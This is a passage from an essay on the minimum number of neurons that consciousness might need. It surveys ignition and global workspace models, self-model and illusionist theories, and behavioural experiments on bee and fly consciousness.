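Dehaene and Changeux call this sudden takeover ignition. The basic mechanism needs only one group of neurons that excite each other, and a simple equation is enough to illustrate it. Let *x* be the proportion of the group that is active, and suppose that the proportion active at the next step is

*x*<sub>next</sub> = *x*² / (*x*² + 0.16)

Activity stays the same from one step to the next if it is at 0, 0.2 or 0.8. But 0.2 is unstable, because activity slightly below it dies away and activity slightly above it grows. If one stimulus briefly activates 19% of the group and another activates 21%, activity dies away after the first stimulus stops but grows after the second stops.

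| Steps after the stimulus | Weaker stimulus | Stronger stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The stimuli are almost the same strength, but one leaves no trace and the other leaves four-fifths of the group active without further input.

Ignition also depends on how easily the neurons excite each other. With 0.16 in the equation, the group gives half its maximum response when 40% of it is active. If the neurons were less excitable, so that this response required more than 50% to be active, the equation would have no stable value above zero, and no stimulus could ignite the group. This could help explain how a brain can lose the ability to ignite without losing any neurons.

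### Whether ignition makes the number of neurons matter

Ignition turns a small difference in the strength of the input, or in how excitable the neurons are, into a difference in what the network does. The equation uses a proportion rather than a number of neurons, so it is the same for ten neurons as for ten billion.

The number of neurons does matter if they are unreliable. Suppose a group ignites when at least 20% of its neurons fire, and a stimulus gives each neuron a 25% chance of firing. With ten neurons, fewer than two will fire about a quarter of the time, and the activity will die out. With 1,000 neurons, fewer than 200 will fire only about once in 10,000 trials. A large group therefore switches more reliably than a small one, much as the large magnet holds its alignment while a small one keeps flipping.

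This is a better justification for a minimum size than choosing a number. But it gives a minimum in the hundreds or thousands, perhaps more in a real brain, where neurons tend to fire together and their errors cancel out less. It gives no minimum for reliable electronic parts. Two NAND gates, each feeding its output to the other, can hold a state after the pulse that caused it has ended, and computers use circuits like this as memory. Ignition by itself is therefore as open to the objection from tiny networks as recurrence is.

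Ulysse Klatzmann and colleagues published a more realistic model in 2025. They simulated dozens of areas of macaque cortex, using measurements of how strongly the areas connect, and gave the model the task of detecting a faint stimulus. Detected stimuli set off lasting activity across many areas, while missed ones caused only a brief response. The model describes the average firing of whole groups of neurons, so it has no individual neurons to count. It supports the idea that connections between areas can produce all-or-nothing responses, but we can't use it to determine whether a monkey with a tenth as many neurons and the same pattern of connections would be conscious.

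The evidence that ignition accompanies human experience is also mixed, because the Cogitate Consortium tested for the burst the theory predicted and mostly didn't find it.

Blindsight, which Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka discuss in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, is better evidence against the plain amount view. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but if they have to guess, they can often locate an object there or tell which way it is moving. The primary visual cortex makes up only about 3% of the surface of the human cortex, so a person can lose conscious vision in part of the field with most of the cortex intact. Tamietto and colleagues think the damage disrupts the broadcasting that conscious vision requires. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could say that it disrupts feedback within the visual system, so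 blindsight doesn't show whether that theory or global workspace theory is right.

### Why a workspace is useful in a large brain

Suppose a brain has specialised modules for vision, hearing, memory and so on, and each may need information from any other. Linking each module directly to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links for *n* modules. With a central hub, each module needs only one link to the hub and one from it, for a total of 2*n*.

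| Modules | Direct links | Links through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 2,000 |

The saving is larger than it looks, because a link in a diagram usually stands for many connections. In most of Shanahan's visual maps, each neuron takes 32 inputs from the map before it, so one link between two maps of 4,096 neurons contains 131,072 connections. Ten such maps would need about 11.8 million connections if each linked directly to every other, but about 2.6 million with a hub.

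But a hub of this kind can pass on only one message at a time, so the modules have to compete to use it. This explains why competition and broadcast occur together, and why a brain with many specialised parts might benefit from both.

With two or three modules, a hub saves nothing. A defender of global workspace theory could use this to explain why we shouldn't expect to find workspaces in very small nervous systems. But it doesn't answer the small network argument, because someone could still build a hub for two modules, and the theory's defenders would have to say whether that workspace is conscious.

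Shanahan compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and warns against thinking of it as a separate part of the brain. He suggests that long fibres between cortical areas, or from the thalamus to the cortex, might provide this infrastructure. On this view, it isn't clear which neurons to count, because the neurons with long fibres may also do specialised work, and the workspace is useless without modules to send it information.

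### The Conscious Turing Machine

In 2021 the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum described the Conscious Turing Machine, an abstract design for a workspace that, unlike the brain simulations, has no neurons. Many processors each submit a piece of information with a weight reflecting its importance. The pieces compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the final winner enters a short-term memory that holds one piece at a time. The machine then broadcasts it to every processor while the next competition is already under way.

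The Blums envision ten million or more processors. A tournament among ten million needs only 24 rounds, because doubling the number of competitors adds just one round. The tournament would also work with two processors and a single round, so the design sets only a trivial minimum.

However, the Blums think consciousness depends on more than competition and broadcast. Their machine also has an expressive inner language, Brainish, which it uses for inner speech, images and sensations, and which they consider a key part of the feeling of consciousness. This requirement might rule out a machine with two processors. But as Albantakis points out, the Blums have yet to work out Brainish in detail, and they leave the nature of the feeling unspecified. They even suggest that integrated information theory might help to explain it. Until someone specifies Brainish, nobody can calculate how many neurons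 or transistors a system would need to use it.

### What the simulations leave out

These models start with much of the work already done. Vasas and Chittka's four neurons receive a signal that already separates one item from the next. A script trained Shanahan's robot beforehand on what follows each turn, and the robot's world contains only three objects. None of the networks has to learn for itself over a lifetime, remember thousands of places or control a living body. If a workspace is conscious only when it connects modules that do these things, most of the neurons it needs will be in the modules, and we can learn little about the total from a small workspace model.

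The units in these models are also much simpler than many biological neurons. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the rat cortex. The network predicted the modeled neuron's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals that arrived at its synapses. A good match required five to eight layers of artificial units. When they removed from the neuron model a type of receptor that lets nearby signals on a dendrite strengthen each other, one hidden layer was enough.

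The result means that 2,000 simulated units and 2,000 cortical neurons don't do the same amount of processing. A workspace of simple units might need fewer cells if it were rebuilt from cortical neurons, while one copied from the cortex might need many more artificial units than the cortex uses neurons. But it would be a mistake to multiply every neuron count by the number of units in the network that reproduces a single neuron. Reproducing everything a neuron does may take far more than reproducing the part that matters for consciousness, and a better designer might find a smaller network that works as well.

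A more basic problem is that global workspace theory does not define a broadcast exactly. Shanahan looked for similar patterns in different areas, while Dehaene and Changeux looked for activity that spreads and lasts. Another researcher could require a broadcast to reach every module, or only most of them. Albantakis adds that a large workspace may contain smaller groups of neurons that meet the same conditions. Unlike integrated information theory, global workspace theory has no rule for deciding whether those groups are conscious too.

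Chittka's recent work is more cautious than the 2009 press release. In January 2026, he and his co-authors treated the minimum for visual awareness as an open question. They suggested that dense feedback loops in an insect's brain might make visual information widely available, as broadcasting does in the cortex, but with far fewer neurons. They did not say how many, and proposed experiments on bees to test whether such loops support any awareness.

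## Must the algorithm include a model of itself?

A brain could make visual information available to all its other processes without representing that it was seeing. Some people think such a brain would have no experiences, however many neurons it had, because consciousness needs a reflective self-model, which is a system's representation of itself and its own mental activity. If they are right, many animals may not be conscious.

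### Yudkowsky's view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, holds a particularly strong version of this view. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that neither chickens nor GPT-3, a language model from 2020, are sentient. *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*, a critical post by the blogger Jemist, quotes his explanation that consciousness starts with a "cognitively reflective, self-modely thing". He argues that once a system has that, even a process as simple as adjusting the weights of a neural network can feel like something, because the system represents a person it is happening to.

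On this view, a chicken could burn its foot, pull it away and avoid the hot surface afterwards without feeling any pain, because its brain may not represent anyone as being hurt.

Jemist takes Yudkowsky to mean that self-modelling is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and gives the theory a probability of about 15%. Jemist complains that Yudkowsky never explains why he rules out the many other strange things brains do, such as predicting their own sensory input and binding separate features into one scene.

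Nate Soares replied that this misreads Yudkowsky, his colleague. According to Soares, Yudkowsky starts by asking what causes people to talk about consciousness, for example to insist that red has a quality they can't put into words. He then looks for an algorithm that would make the same claims for the same reasons. Requiring the same reasons excludes a recording of someone saying "I am in pain". Soares thinks the algorithm has to do many things, and that the mirror test is a decent proxy for at least one of them. In this test, researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watch whether it touches the mark on its own body.

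Starting with people's reports makes sense because they are the best evidence we have. But Soares says that Yudkowsky has not named the items on his list, so nobody else can check whether chickens lack them or estimate how many neurons they would take. The one proxy we know about, the mirror test, doesn't clearly favour large brains. In 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, passed a version of it, although other researchers dispute what the result means.

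Soares also grants that a conscious system need not make the claims humans make about consciousness. An algorithm that explained why we make those claims would therefore not show that chickens have no experiences. We would also need to know which parts of the algorithm produce the experience and which only produce the talk.

### Consciousness after language

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, reaches a similar conclusion with much less confidence. His argument in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (Bensinger, 2021) is evolutionary. Before language, natural selection affected what animals did but put little direct pressure on how their inner states fitted together. Once people could describe themselves, others could check their stories. Someone who says she is too ill to work has to keep her story consistent with what she says later and what she said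 last week. Selection would then favour a brain that keeps a unified account of its present state, past actions and plans, as if they belonged to one consistent person. Bensinger suspects that consciousness is a complicated adaptation of this kind.

His very tentative best guess is that only humans are conscious. He gives adult chickens a 10% to 40% chance of being conscious, and thinks even 10% is enough reason to care about their welfare.

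Michael St Jules, replying in the comments, asks what is special about a verbal story. Many animals combine information from several senses, weigh one need against another and direct their attention. Trainers can teach some of them to respond in a particular way to their own emotions, and they then do so when a new situation causes the same emotion. He thinks animals may have a more limited overall representation of their own state, or several at once.

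A rabbit might be an example of the second possibility. Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes teaching a rabbit to fear something it sees with only one eye. When the rabbit sees the same thing with the other eye, it isn't afraid. If Dennett is right, a rabbit's brain is much less unified than ours. That is a good reason not to imagine its experience as ours without the clever reasoning, but it doesn't show that the rabbit has no experience. Language probably did make a detailed and consistent self-description more useful, but Bensinger's argument gives us less reason to think that simpler self-descriptions came with no experience.

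### Whether self-modelling comes in degrees

Bensinger compares consciousness to a piston steam engine. The engine needs particular parts that work together, and a rock is not a very weak steam engine. Someone who didn't know how engines work might think everything was a little like one, but would give this up after looking inside. Bensinger expects the same to happen with consciousness.

The essayist Brian Tomasik takes almost the opposite view. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014), he argues that our consciousness consists entirely of what our brains compute, and that no sharp line separates conscious computations from the rest, because any feature that might distinguish them comes in degrees. For example, a signal can reach two other processes, or ten, or a thousand, and no particular number makes it a global broadcast. He concludes that all computations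 have some kind of consciousness, though perhaps a very alien kind. Since he counts every lawlike physical process as a computation, this is a form of panpsychism.

Self-modelling seems to come in degrees too. When an animal turns its head, the whole scene moves across its eyes, and a brain that discounts this movement is keeping track of something about itself. A monkey that knows whether it remembers an answer represents more about itself, and a person who wonders why she is in a bad mood represents more still. Tomasik made a similar point in reply to Bensinger, saying that human language is complicated and unusual but other animals still communicate. Even so, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that chickens almost entirely lack the things he would care about most in human brains.

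Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* contains notes from Tomasik's discussion of the question with Muehlhauser. Both are functionalists who see no sharp boundary around consciousness. Tomasik thinks each relevant feature, such as the ability to learn from rewards or to monitor one's own thinking, makes a system more conscious, while Muehlhauser thinks the features have to interact in the right way before there is any consciousness at all.

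Tomasik defends his side by arguing that everything resembles everything else to some extent, so an electron fits the concept "conscious" very slightly, just as a turtle fits the concept "mammal" very slightly. Muehlhauser replies that an electron isn't even slightly furniture, although the concept of furniture has fuzzy edges. I think Muehlhauser is right, because saying that electrons are conscious only in the sense in which they are furniture tells us nothing about whether they have experiences.

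Underlying this is a disagreement about whether we discover that a mind is conscious or decide to call it conscious. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares asking whether a mind is conscious to asking whether a rock is a table when people eat a picnic on it. Once we know everything about the rock, we only have to decide whether to call it a table. For a crab, we would decide whether its brain processes are similar enough to our suffering for us to care about them. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the crab hurts, regardless of what we care about, will reject the comparison.

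Fuzzy borders don't settle whether consciousness appears suddenly or gradually as a system gains parts. An adding circuit with one gate missing gives wrong answers rather than a slightly weaker kind of addition, but a program that recognises faces may only make a few more mistakes after losing some of its units. A commenter on Jemist's post notes that hearing and vision also depend on particular algorithms, and animals can have more or less of both. So even if consciousness is an algorithm, we would need to know which one before we could say whether it works more like addition or vision.

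### Complexity and the range of conscious animals

In his 2017 report, Muehlhauser asks how many components consciousness needs and how precisely they have to fit together. The simpler consciousness is, the more common it should be among animals, other things being equal, just as life is more common than multicellular life.

Under panpsychism, the simplest view, consciousness is universal. The philosopher Michael Tye's theory is more demanding. Roughly, a conscious state must carry detailed information about the world or the body and be ready to guide beliefs and actions. Tye concludes that some insects are conscious. Muehlhauser thinks the theory also seems to imply that some webcams are, though he suspects Tye would disagree.

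Higher-order theories usually require all this plus a representation of the state, so they imply that consciousness is rarer. Unconscious vision gives some support to the extra requirement. The dorsal stream, a visual pathway that helps people reach for and grasp things, seems to come very close to meeting Tye's conditions, but as far as anyone can tell, people don't experience what it processes. Muehlhauser leans towards higher-order theories for reasons like this. He also thinks that, outside physics, early progress in a science tends to make its models more complicated, so future theories of consciousness may be more complex than today's.

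He finds it hard to imagine how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* could support consciousness if consciousness is fairly complex. He finds this easier to imagine for the Gazami crab, which he says has about 100,000 neurons. But he can also imagine that a chimpanzee's brain happens to lack the right organisation.

He thinks that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious, and that insects probably aren't. He gives rainbow trout a probability of 60%, fruit flies 10% and Gazami crabs 7%. He finds it hard to justify going below 5% for any animal with at least a couple of orders of magnitude more neurons than the worm, or about 30,000. He calls his probabilities "made-up", and they reflect how little he thinks anyone knows, so the 30,000 figure is not an estimate of the minimum number of neurons needed for consciousness.

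Total processing power is one of four factors that influenced these numbers, along with how closely the animal is related to us, how similar its brain is to ours and how sophisticated its behaviour seems. He included processing power partly because a brain that does more processing probably performs a wider range of computations, so it is more likely to perform the right one. Someone who thinks that only the kind of computation matters can therefore still treat a high neuron count as evidence of consciousness.

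### Illusionism

A self-model is also central to illusionism, the view that consciousness as we describe it is a product of the brain's model of itself. Muehlhauser and Bensinger both accept this view. Michael Graziano, whose attention schema theory is a version of illusionism, explains it in *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) with the example of a man, Bob, looking at an apple.

Bob says there is a red apple in front of him. Light from the apple reaches his eyes, his visual system builds a model of the apple, and this model informs his thoughts and then his speech. The model is simplified, because the apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths and Bob's brain reduces it to one colour.

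Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. He couldn't think or say this unless his brain contained information to that effect, so Graziano argues that it must contain a model that depicts him as having an experience. Since the brain's models always simplify, whatever this one represents is probably not quite what Bob describes. Graziano compares the model to a repeatedly photocopied photograph of a house. The house is real, but it isn't flat, blurry and three inches tall. He suggests that "caricature" may be better than "illusion", because many people take "illusion" to mean that nothing is there. Some illusionists do hold that nothing we would call phenomenal consciousness exists.

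Graziano's main argument against other theories is that they explain only half of what they need to. They try to explain how neurons produce a feeling. But if the feeling is something extra, they also have to explain how it changes the activity of neurons so that Bob can report it, and nobody has found neurons that detect feelings. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experience is a separate product of the brain. It is much less of a problem for someone who thinks experience is some of the brain's activity, because that activity can cause Bob's report.

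If illusionism is true, the number of neurons that consciousness needs depends on how elaborate the self-model has to be. A few units could track where attention is directed, but it would presumably take far more to represent a lasting self with private experiences that it can't fully describe, and to make that representation available for reasoning and speech. Illusionists agree that there is a self-model but disagree about how much it has to contain.

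They also disagree about what follows for animals. In the comments on Bensinger's post, Matthew Barnett argues that if conscious pain is partly a trick of self-description, then the difference between pain we notice and pain we don't matters less than it seemed. He therefore extends some concern to creatures that can't reflect. Bensinger replies that the machinery behind the illusion is real and specific, and that we should still care whether a squirrel has it. Illusionism is compatible with either position.

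### What a self-model costs

Several research groups have built small systems that represent something about their own processing.

In 2010, Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans published simulations of people who make a judgement and then bet on whether it is right. Earlier experiments had found that a patient with blindsight did not reliably bet high when his guesses about his blind field were correct. Each simulation used two connected networks. The first learned a task, such as reproducing a pattern. The second received a comparison of the first network's input and output, and learned to bet high when the first had probably succeeded. When the researchers degraded the patterns, the first network still did better than chance, but the bets no longer closely matched its successes. The blindsight model had only a few hundred units in total.

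Andrew Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether a model of attention helps a system control its attention. Their simulated agent had to catch a falling ball on a 10 × 10 grid. Visual noise covered the grid except inside a small window that the agent could move, which represented its attention. The attention schema was a second grid showing where the window was. With the schema, the agent learned to follow the ball and catch it. When the researchers switched the schema off after training, the agent's performance dropped sharply. Agents that never had a schema learned poorly, because they had trouble working out where the window was, although in principle they had enough information to do so.

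Wilterson and Graziano built an attention schema into their agent. In 2024, Lotta Piefke and colleagues instead gave a similar agent spare capacity and let the agent learn how to use it. The harder it was for the agent to tell where its attention was, the more of this capacity it used to track its attention. The same year, Kathryn Farrell, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano found that networks with an attention schema were better at judging what other networks were attending to, and that a general increase in complexity didn't explain the improvement. This is evidence that the kind of processing mattered for this task, although the task didn't test consciousness.

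*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a program by Muehlhauser and the programmer Buck Shlegeris that produces some of the puzzling claims people make about their experiences. The program is written in Python and has no neurons. A user tells it that it has "experienced" a colour, which it stores as a number from 0 to 255. When the user asks a question, a general-purpose theorem prover derives the answer from a list of axioms.

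The prover receives only the differences between the stored numbers, not the numbers themselves. Suppose the agent sees three colours, stored as 20, 30 and 60. It can work out that the first is more like the second than the third, because the differences are 10 and 40. But if the user asks whether the first colour is 20, it answers that it doesn't know. It judges that each colour has a definite quality, but it can't say what that quality is.

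The agent also concludes that another agent could have an inverted spectrum, seeing red where the first sees green. Differences alone can't rule this out, because if a second agent stored 235, 225 and 195 for the same three colours, the differences would still be 10, 30 and 40, and both agents would give the same answers.

Finally, the agent judges that it can be wrong about the world but not about its own experiences. According to its built-in theory, an illusion of an apple affects you just as a real apple would, even though no apple is there. An illusion of an experience would have to affect you just as the experience does, but being affected in that way is what having the experience means. So the agent concludes that such an illusion is impossible.

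### Whether these are the right self-models

None of these systems has the self-model that the theories describe. The betting network represents how likely it is to be right, but it doesn't represent itself as having an experience. Wilterson and Graziano's agent has a map of its attention, but Graziano doesn't think this is enough. In a 2021 passage that St Jules quotes in the comments on Bensinger's post, he imagines a machine that represents its attention as a moray eel darting around. If it could speak, it would claim to have an eel rather than consciousness. A machine with no attention would still claim to be conscious if its self-model depicted a subtle, nonphysical essence inside it.

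The Python agent comes closest, because it produces claims of the right kind. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a program whose "pleasure" variable contains the word "infinity". He suspects that it has no moral value, and it is hard to see how the label could matter when nothing in the program uses it. The agent is a better candidate because it can't describe its colours for a real reason, which is that its reasoning has no access to the numbers. But its programmers wrote the axioms to get these judgements, and it produces very few others. Muehlhauser doesn't think it is close to having moral status.

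He had hoped adding more mechanisms would eventually produce a program that matched human consciousness feature by feature, until people doubted whether anything was missing. He became less hopeful during the project. Much of the code had nothing to do with consciousness and was there only to make the theorem prover work. He also decided that even with ten mechanisms, a convincing explanation of the program would be too long for most people to read.

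These projects show that representing one fact about your own processing takes little computation. They also suggest that most of the processing goes into using that representation. The rule that hides the colour numbers is trivial, but the agent needs a theorem prover to draw conclusions from what is left. Higher-order theories faced the same dilemma over tiny networks, which could easily include a bare second stage, while it was too hard to define what would count as a real thought. We can't give a minimum number of neurons for a self-model until someone specifies how rich it has to be.

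### Babies and absorbed adults

The most obvious objection to Yudkowsky's view is that some people seem to be conscious without reflecting. A newborn presumably has no concept of itself as a thinker. A climber making a difficult move isn't thinking about her own mind, but she seems to see and feel the rock.

Yudkowsky largely accepts these consequences. He would be "fairies-in-the-garden shocked" to learn that newborn babies are sentient. He would still be very averse to causing a baby pain, partly because he worries that it could make the person's later, conscious life worse. He isn't sure that people are conscious when they are deeply absorbed, and he seriously considers that he may be conscious "only during the moments I happen to wonder whether I am conscious".

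This is less absurd than it sounds. Checking whether you are conscious involves reflecting, so you will always find that you are, just as you always find the fridge light on when you open the door. The climber's memory of the rock doesn't show that she experienced it while climbing, because she might first have the experience when she recalls it. Absorption can also remove some experiences, as when Muehlhauser felt no pain from his twisted ankle until the play had ended.

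But Muehlhauser presumably still saw the game while he wasn't feeling his ankle. If absorption removed all experience, we would expect people to describe it as a gap, like dreamless sleep, but they often describe it as unusually vivid. A theory could dismiss these descriptions as false memories, but it would then be rejecting a large share of the reports that any theory of consciousness has to rely on. Yudkowsky's own method starts from what people say about consciousness.

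A better reply is that the self-model doesn't require deliberate reflection. According to Graziano, the model that depicts experience is automatic, like the visual model of the apple, which Bob can't change by deciding to see a banana. The climber's brain could run such a model without her thinking about it, and a baby's brain might too.

This reply avoids the theory's strangest consequences, but it also makes other animals harder to exclude. An automatic model that needs no language or concept of a mind could have evolved long before humans did. According to St Jules, Graziano thinks that mammals, birds and reptiles are conscious, gives octopuses even odds, and is very sceptical about fish and insects. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than twice as many as a chicken and far more than most lizards, so he can't be ranking these animals by neuron count.

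## What do the smallest animal brains show?

Graziano is very sceptical that insects are conscious, but Andrew Barron, who studies bee brains, and the philosopher Colin Klein argue in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016) that insects have experiences. They think a brain can be conscious without a cortex or the ability to reflect on itself. If they are right, a honeybee's million or so neurons are enough, and the minimum may be much lower.

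### From the midbrain to the insect brain

*Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016) starts from Merker's theory that structures below the cortex support consciousness. When an animal moves, everything it sees shifts across its eyes, and it has to separate this shift from the movement of other things. According to Merker, the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines signals from the eyes, ears, skin and organs of balance, and removes the effect of the animal's own movement. Other structures track bodily needs such as hunger and store what the animal has learned. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select among competing actions. Merker thinks these structures together maintain a single model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by what it currently needs.

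An insect's brain looks nothing like this, but Klein and Barron find parts that do similar jobs.

| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the moving body among other objects | superior colliculus | central complex |
| Track bodily needs | hypothalamus and related structures | small groups of neurons that adjust the activity of others |
| Learn what things are worth | several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | mushroom bodies |
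| Let possible actions compete | basal ganglia | protocerebrum, the largest part of the brain |

The argument then goes as follows:

1. In humans and other vertebrates, the midbrain and nearby structures are enough for the capacity to have experiences.
2. They provide this capacity by building an integrated model of the moving animal in its surroundings.
3. An insect's brain builds the same kind of model.

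It follows that insects have the capacity for experience too.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the midbrain is enough for experience. A bee could hardly find flowers and get home without some model of where it is, so a critic can accept what the argument says about insect brains and still deny that such a model produces experience. Jonathan Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes the argument as an analogy backed by a specific theory. The analogy is much weaker without that theory, which is Merker's.

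The argument doesn't depend on the number of neurons, and Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, agrees that it shouldn't. He compares consciousness with the copying of DNA, which works the same way for a short strand as for one with millions of units. He thinks extra neurons may add detail or allow more learning without being needed for experience itself. Because human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, everything one eye sees in black and white could fit into about 164,000 pixels, which 164,000 neurons could in principle represent. A fruit fly needs far fewer, since each of its eyes has only about 750 facets. But a camera can hold an image without seeing it, so the number of neurons needed to hold an image may not be enough for conscious vision.

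### Whether a midbrain is enough

In *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016) question whether the midbrain is sufficient for experience and whether it builds the model that drives behaviour.

Klein and Barron's evidence comes from damaged and anaesthetised brains. No single part of the cortex seems indispensable for consciousness, while damage to the midbrain can abolish it. Many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and activity returns to these deeper structures as people wake up. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson objected that some of the studies they cite also mention a contribution from the cortex. One of these studies found that people regained consciousness with "only minimal cortical activity". In *Insect consciousness* (2016), their reply to 19 commentaries, Klein and Barron emphasise the word "minimal", but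 a small contribution can still be necessary.

Blindsight is a harder case for Klein and Barron, because people with blindsight lose conscious vision in part of their visual field even though the superior colliculus is still in place. They answer that the midbrain gives people the capacity to be conscious of anything, and the cortex affects what they are conscious of. They also say they don't need to claim that a human midbrain could produce experiences on its own.

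This makes their position easier to defend but weakens the inference to insects. If the human midbrain supports consciousness only together with a cortex, evidence from humans doesn't show that a similar structure is enough in an animal without one. Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who mostly support the argument, have suggested that in mammals the cortex took over functions that older structures once performed. If so, we may learn very little from human brain damage about whether bees are conscious.

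Allen-Hermanson also asks whether bees could be "natural zombies", which do everything Klein and Barron describe without feeling anything. Many people assume we should prefer this explanation because it is simpler. In 1894, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against attributing an animal's behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it. Klein and Barron reply that Morgan's rule applies only if experience is a "higher" process, and they think experience is old and widespread. This is a fair reply to someone who treats the rule as decisive, but it gives no positive reason to think bees feel anything.

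### A common scale for food and danger

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe in more detail what the insect brain would have to compute. A foraging bee chooses between nectar and pollen, uses energy as it flies, has to avoid predators and benefits from the food only when it gets home. Its brain can't just add these up into one value, because no amount of nectar makes up for being eaten. They propose that the brain puts what the bee senses, needs and remembers into a common format, and uses this combined information to estimate several values for each possible action. They call the system that does this a phenomenal interface, which in insects consists of the central complex and the mushroom bodies.

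They argue that this gives the bee a point of view. It represents the world from where it is, and things attract or repel it depending on its needs. This is much less than Yudkowsky requires, because the bee doesn't need to think of itself as a self.

Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in certain structures is sufficient for consciousness, and try to describe what those structures do. They compare this with the work of Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some are inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. Morgan could check his predictions by counting the offspring of flies, but nobody has an equally direct way to check whether a bee has experiences.

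Robots are also a problem for the theory. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps track of its position and decides where to go, but Klein and Barron doubt that it has a phenomenal interface. They say a system must solve these problems in the right way, using a transformation they call π, which nobody has yet identified. Until someone does, nobody can confirm that a bee and a mouse share it, or that the vacuum cleaner lacks it.

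### Balls, sugar and heat

Experiments on behaviour might help, because they could show that insects do things we associate with feeling.

In 2022, Samadi Galpayage Dona, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave 45 bumblebees a clear path to a feeding area, with small wooden balls off to the sides. Individual bees rolled the balls between 1 and 117 times, although this never earned them food. Another 42 bees had access to two coloured chambers, only one of which contained movable balls. In a later test without balls, these bees preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained them. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, add that young bees rolled balls more than older ones did, as in the play of many vertebrates. They also describe fruit flies that seem to enjoy riding a carousel.

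The choice of colour is good evidence that rolling balls is rewarding, in the sense that it changes what bees do later. A simpler explanation is that young bees evolved a drive to handle objects, perhaps because the practice helps them with flowers. An internal signal could reinforce the behaviour without feeling pleasant, just as programmers can make a program explore by giving it points for trying something new.

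Another experiment tested whether bees can be optimistic. Bumblebees learned that a blue target held sugar water and a green one didn't, so they flew straight to blue and hesitated at green. The researchers then showed them a turquoise target, a colour between the two. Bees that had just received an unexpected five-microlitre drop of sugar water approached turquoise sooner than other bees. The effect depended on dopamine, a chemical involved in reward in mammals too.

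An unexpected taste of sugar probably changes how bees judge an uncertain prospect. According to Chittka and colleagues, later work compared an optimistic bias with two other explanations, greater eagerness to forage and a change in attention, and found the bias most likely. But "bias" here describes a pattern of choices, and a program that raised its estimate of every reward after a good result would have the same bias.

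Also in 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C. The heated feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. When the unheated feeders held the same solution, the bees mostly avoided the heat, but they accepted it more often as the unheated solution became weaker. The feeders were colour-coded, so the bees could use what they had learned rather than just react to the hot surface. This rules out a simple reflex, but a brain could still compare stored values for sugar and heat without the heat hurting.

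### Uncertainty and attention

A self-model would be closer to what higher-order theories require. In 2013, Clint Perry and Barron trained honeybees to tell visual patterns apart. Bees got sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one, but they could also leave without choosing. They seemed to recognize when they were unsure. They left more often when the patterns were hard to tell apart, and this improved their success rate on the trials they completed.

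However, a bee might leave by default whenever neither option attracts it more than the other, without representing its own uncertainty. Klein and Barron give this explanation even though the experiment could have supported their own view. Chittka and colleagues also mention a series of learned associations as a possible explanation.

Insects focus their attention. Honeybees don't learn to tell two camouflaged shapes apart even after long training, but if they first see the shapes without camouflage, they can later find the hidden ones. When a fruit fly attends to a new object, activity in its central complex oscillates 20 to 30 times a second, close to a rhythm that accompanies attention in people. But attention and experience can occur without each other, and similar rhythms don't show that the rest of the processing is similar. Learning which features to look for would also explain the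 honeybees' success.

One proposed test would provide better evidence than another case of clever foraging because it is based on a difference between conscious and unconscious people. If someone hears a series of identical tones followed by a different one, her brain responds to the odd tone even when she is unconscious. But suppose she repeatedly hears three identical tones followed by a different one, and then hears four identical tones. The last tone matches the ones just before it but breaks the larger pattern, and the brain's response to that surprise is linked to awareness. According to Chittka and colleagues, researchers have so far tested flies only with the simpler kind of surprise. Even if flies responded to a break in the larger pattern, a small circuit could perhaps detect it without any experience.

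A behaviour that looks like a sign of emotion may not need a brain. Many animals that can't escape repeated shocks eventually stop trying, even when a way out appears, which looks like despair. Researchers can produce the same state in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords. Chittka and colleagues cite this as a warning, but they also point out that antidepressants relieve the state in some intact insects and probably wouldn't if the brain were disconnected.

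### How the evidence adds up

Chittka and colleagues argue that these results together make it increasingly probable that insects are conscious, though they don't think any one of them proves it. But another 2025 review, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, finds no convincing evidence that insects build internal models of cause and effect, despite their skill at navigating. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) describes a field in which some papers treat the question as settled and others claim that we know nothing about it.

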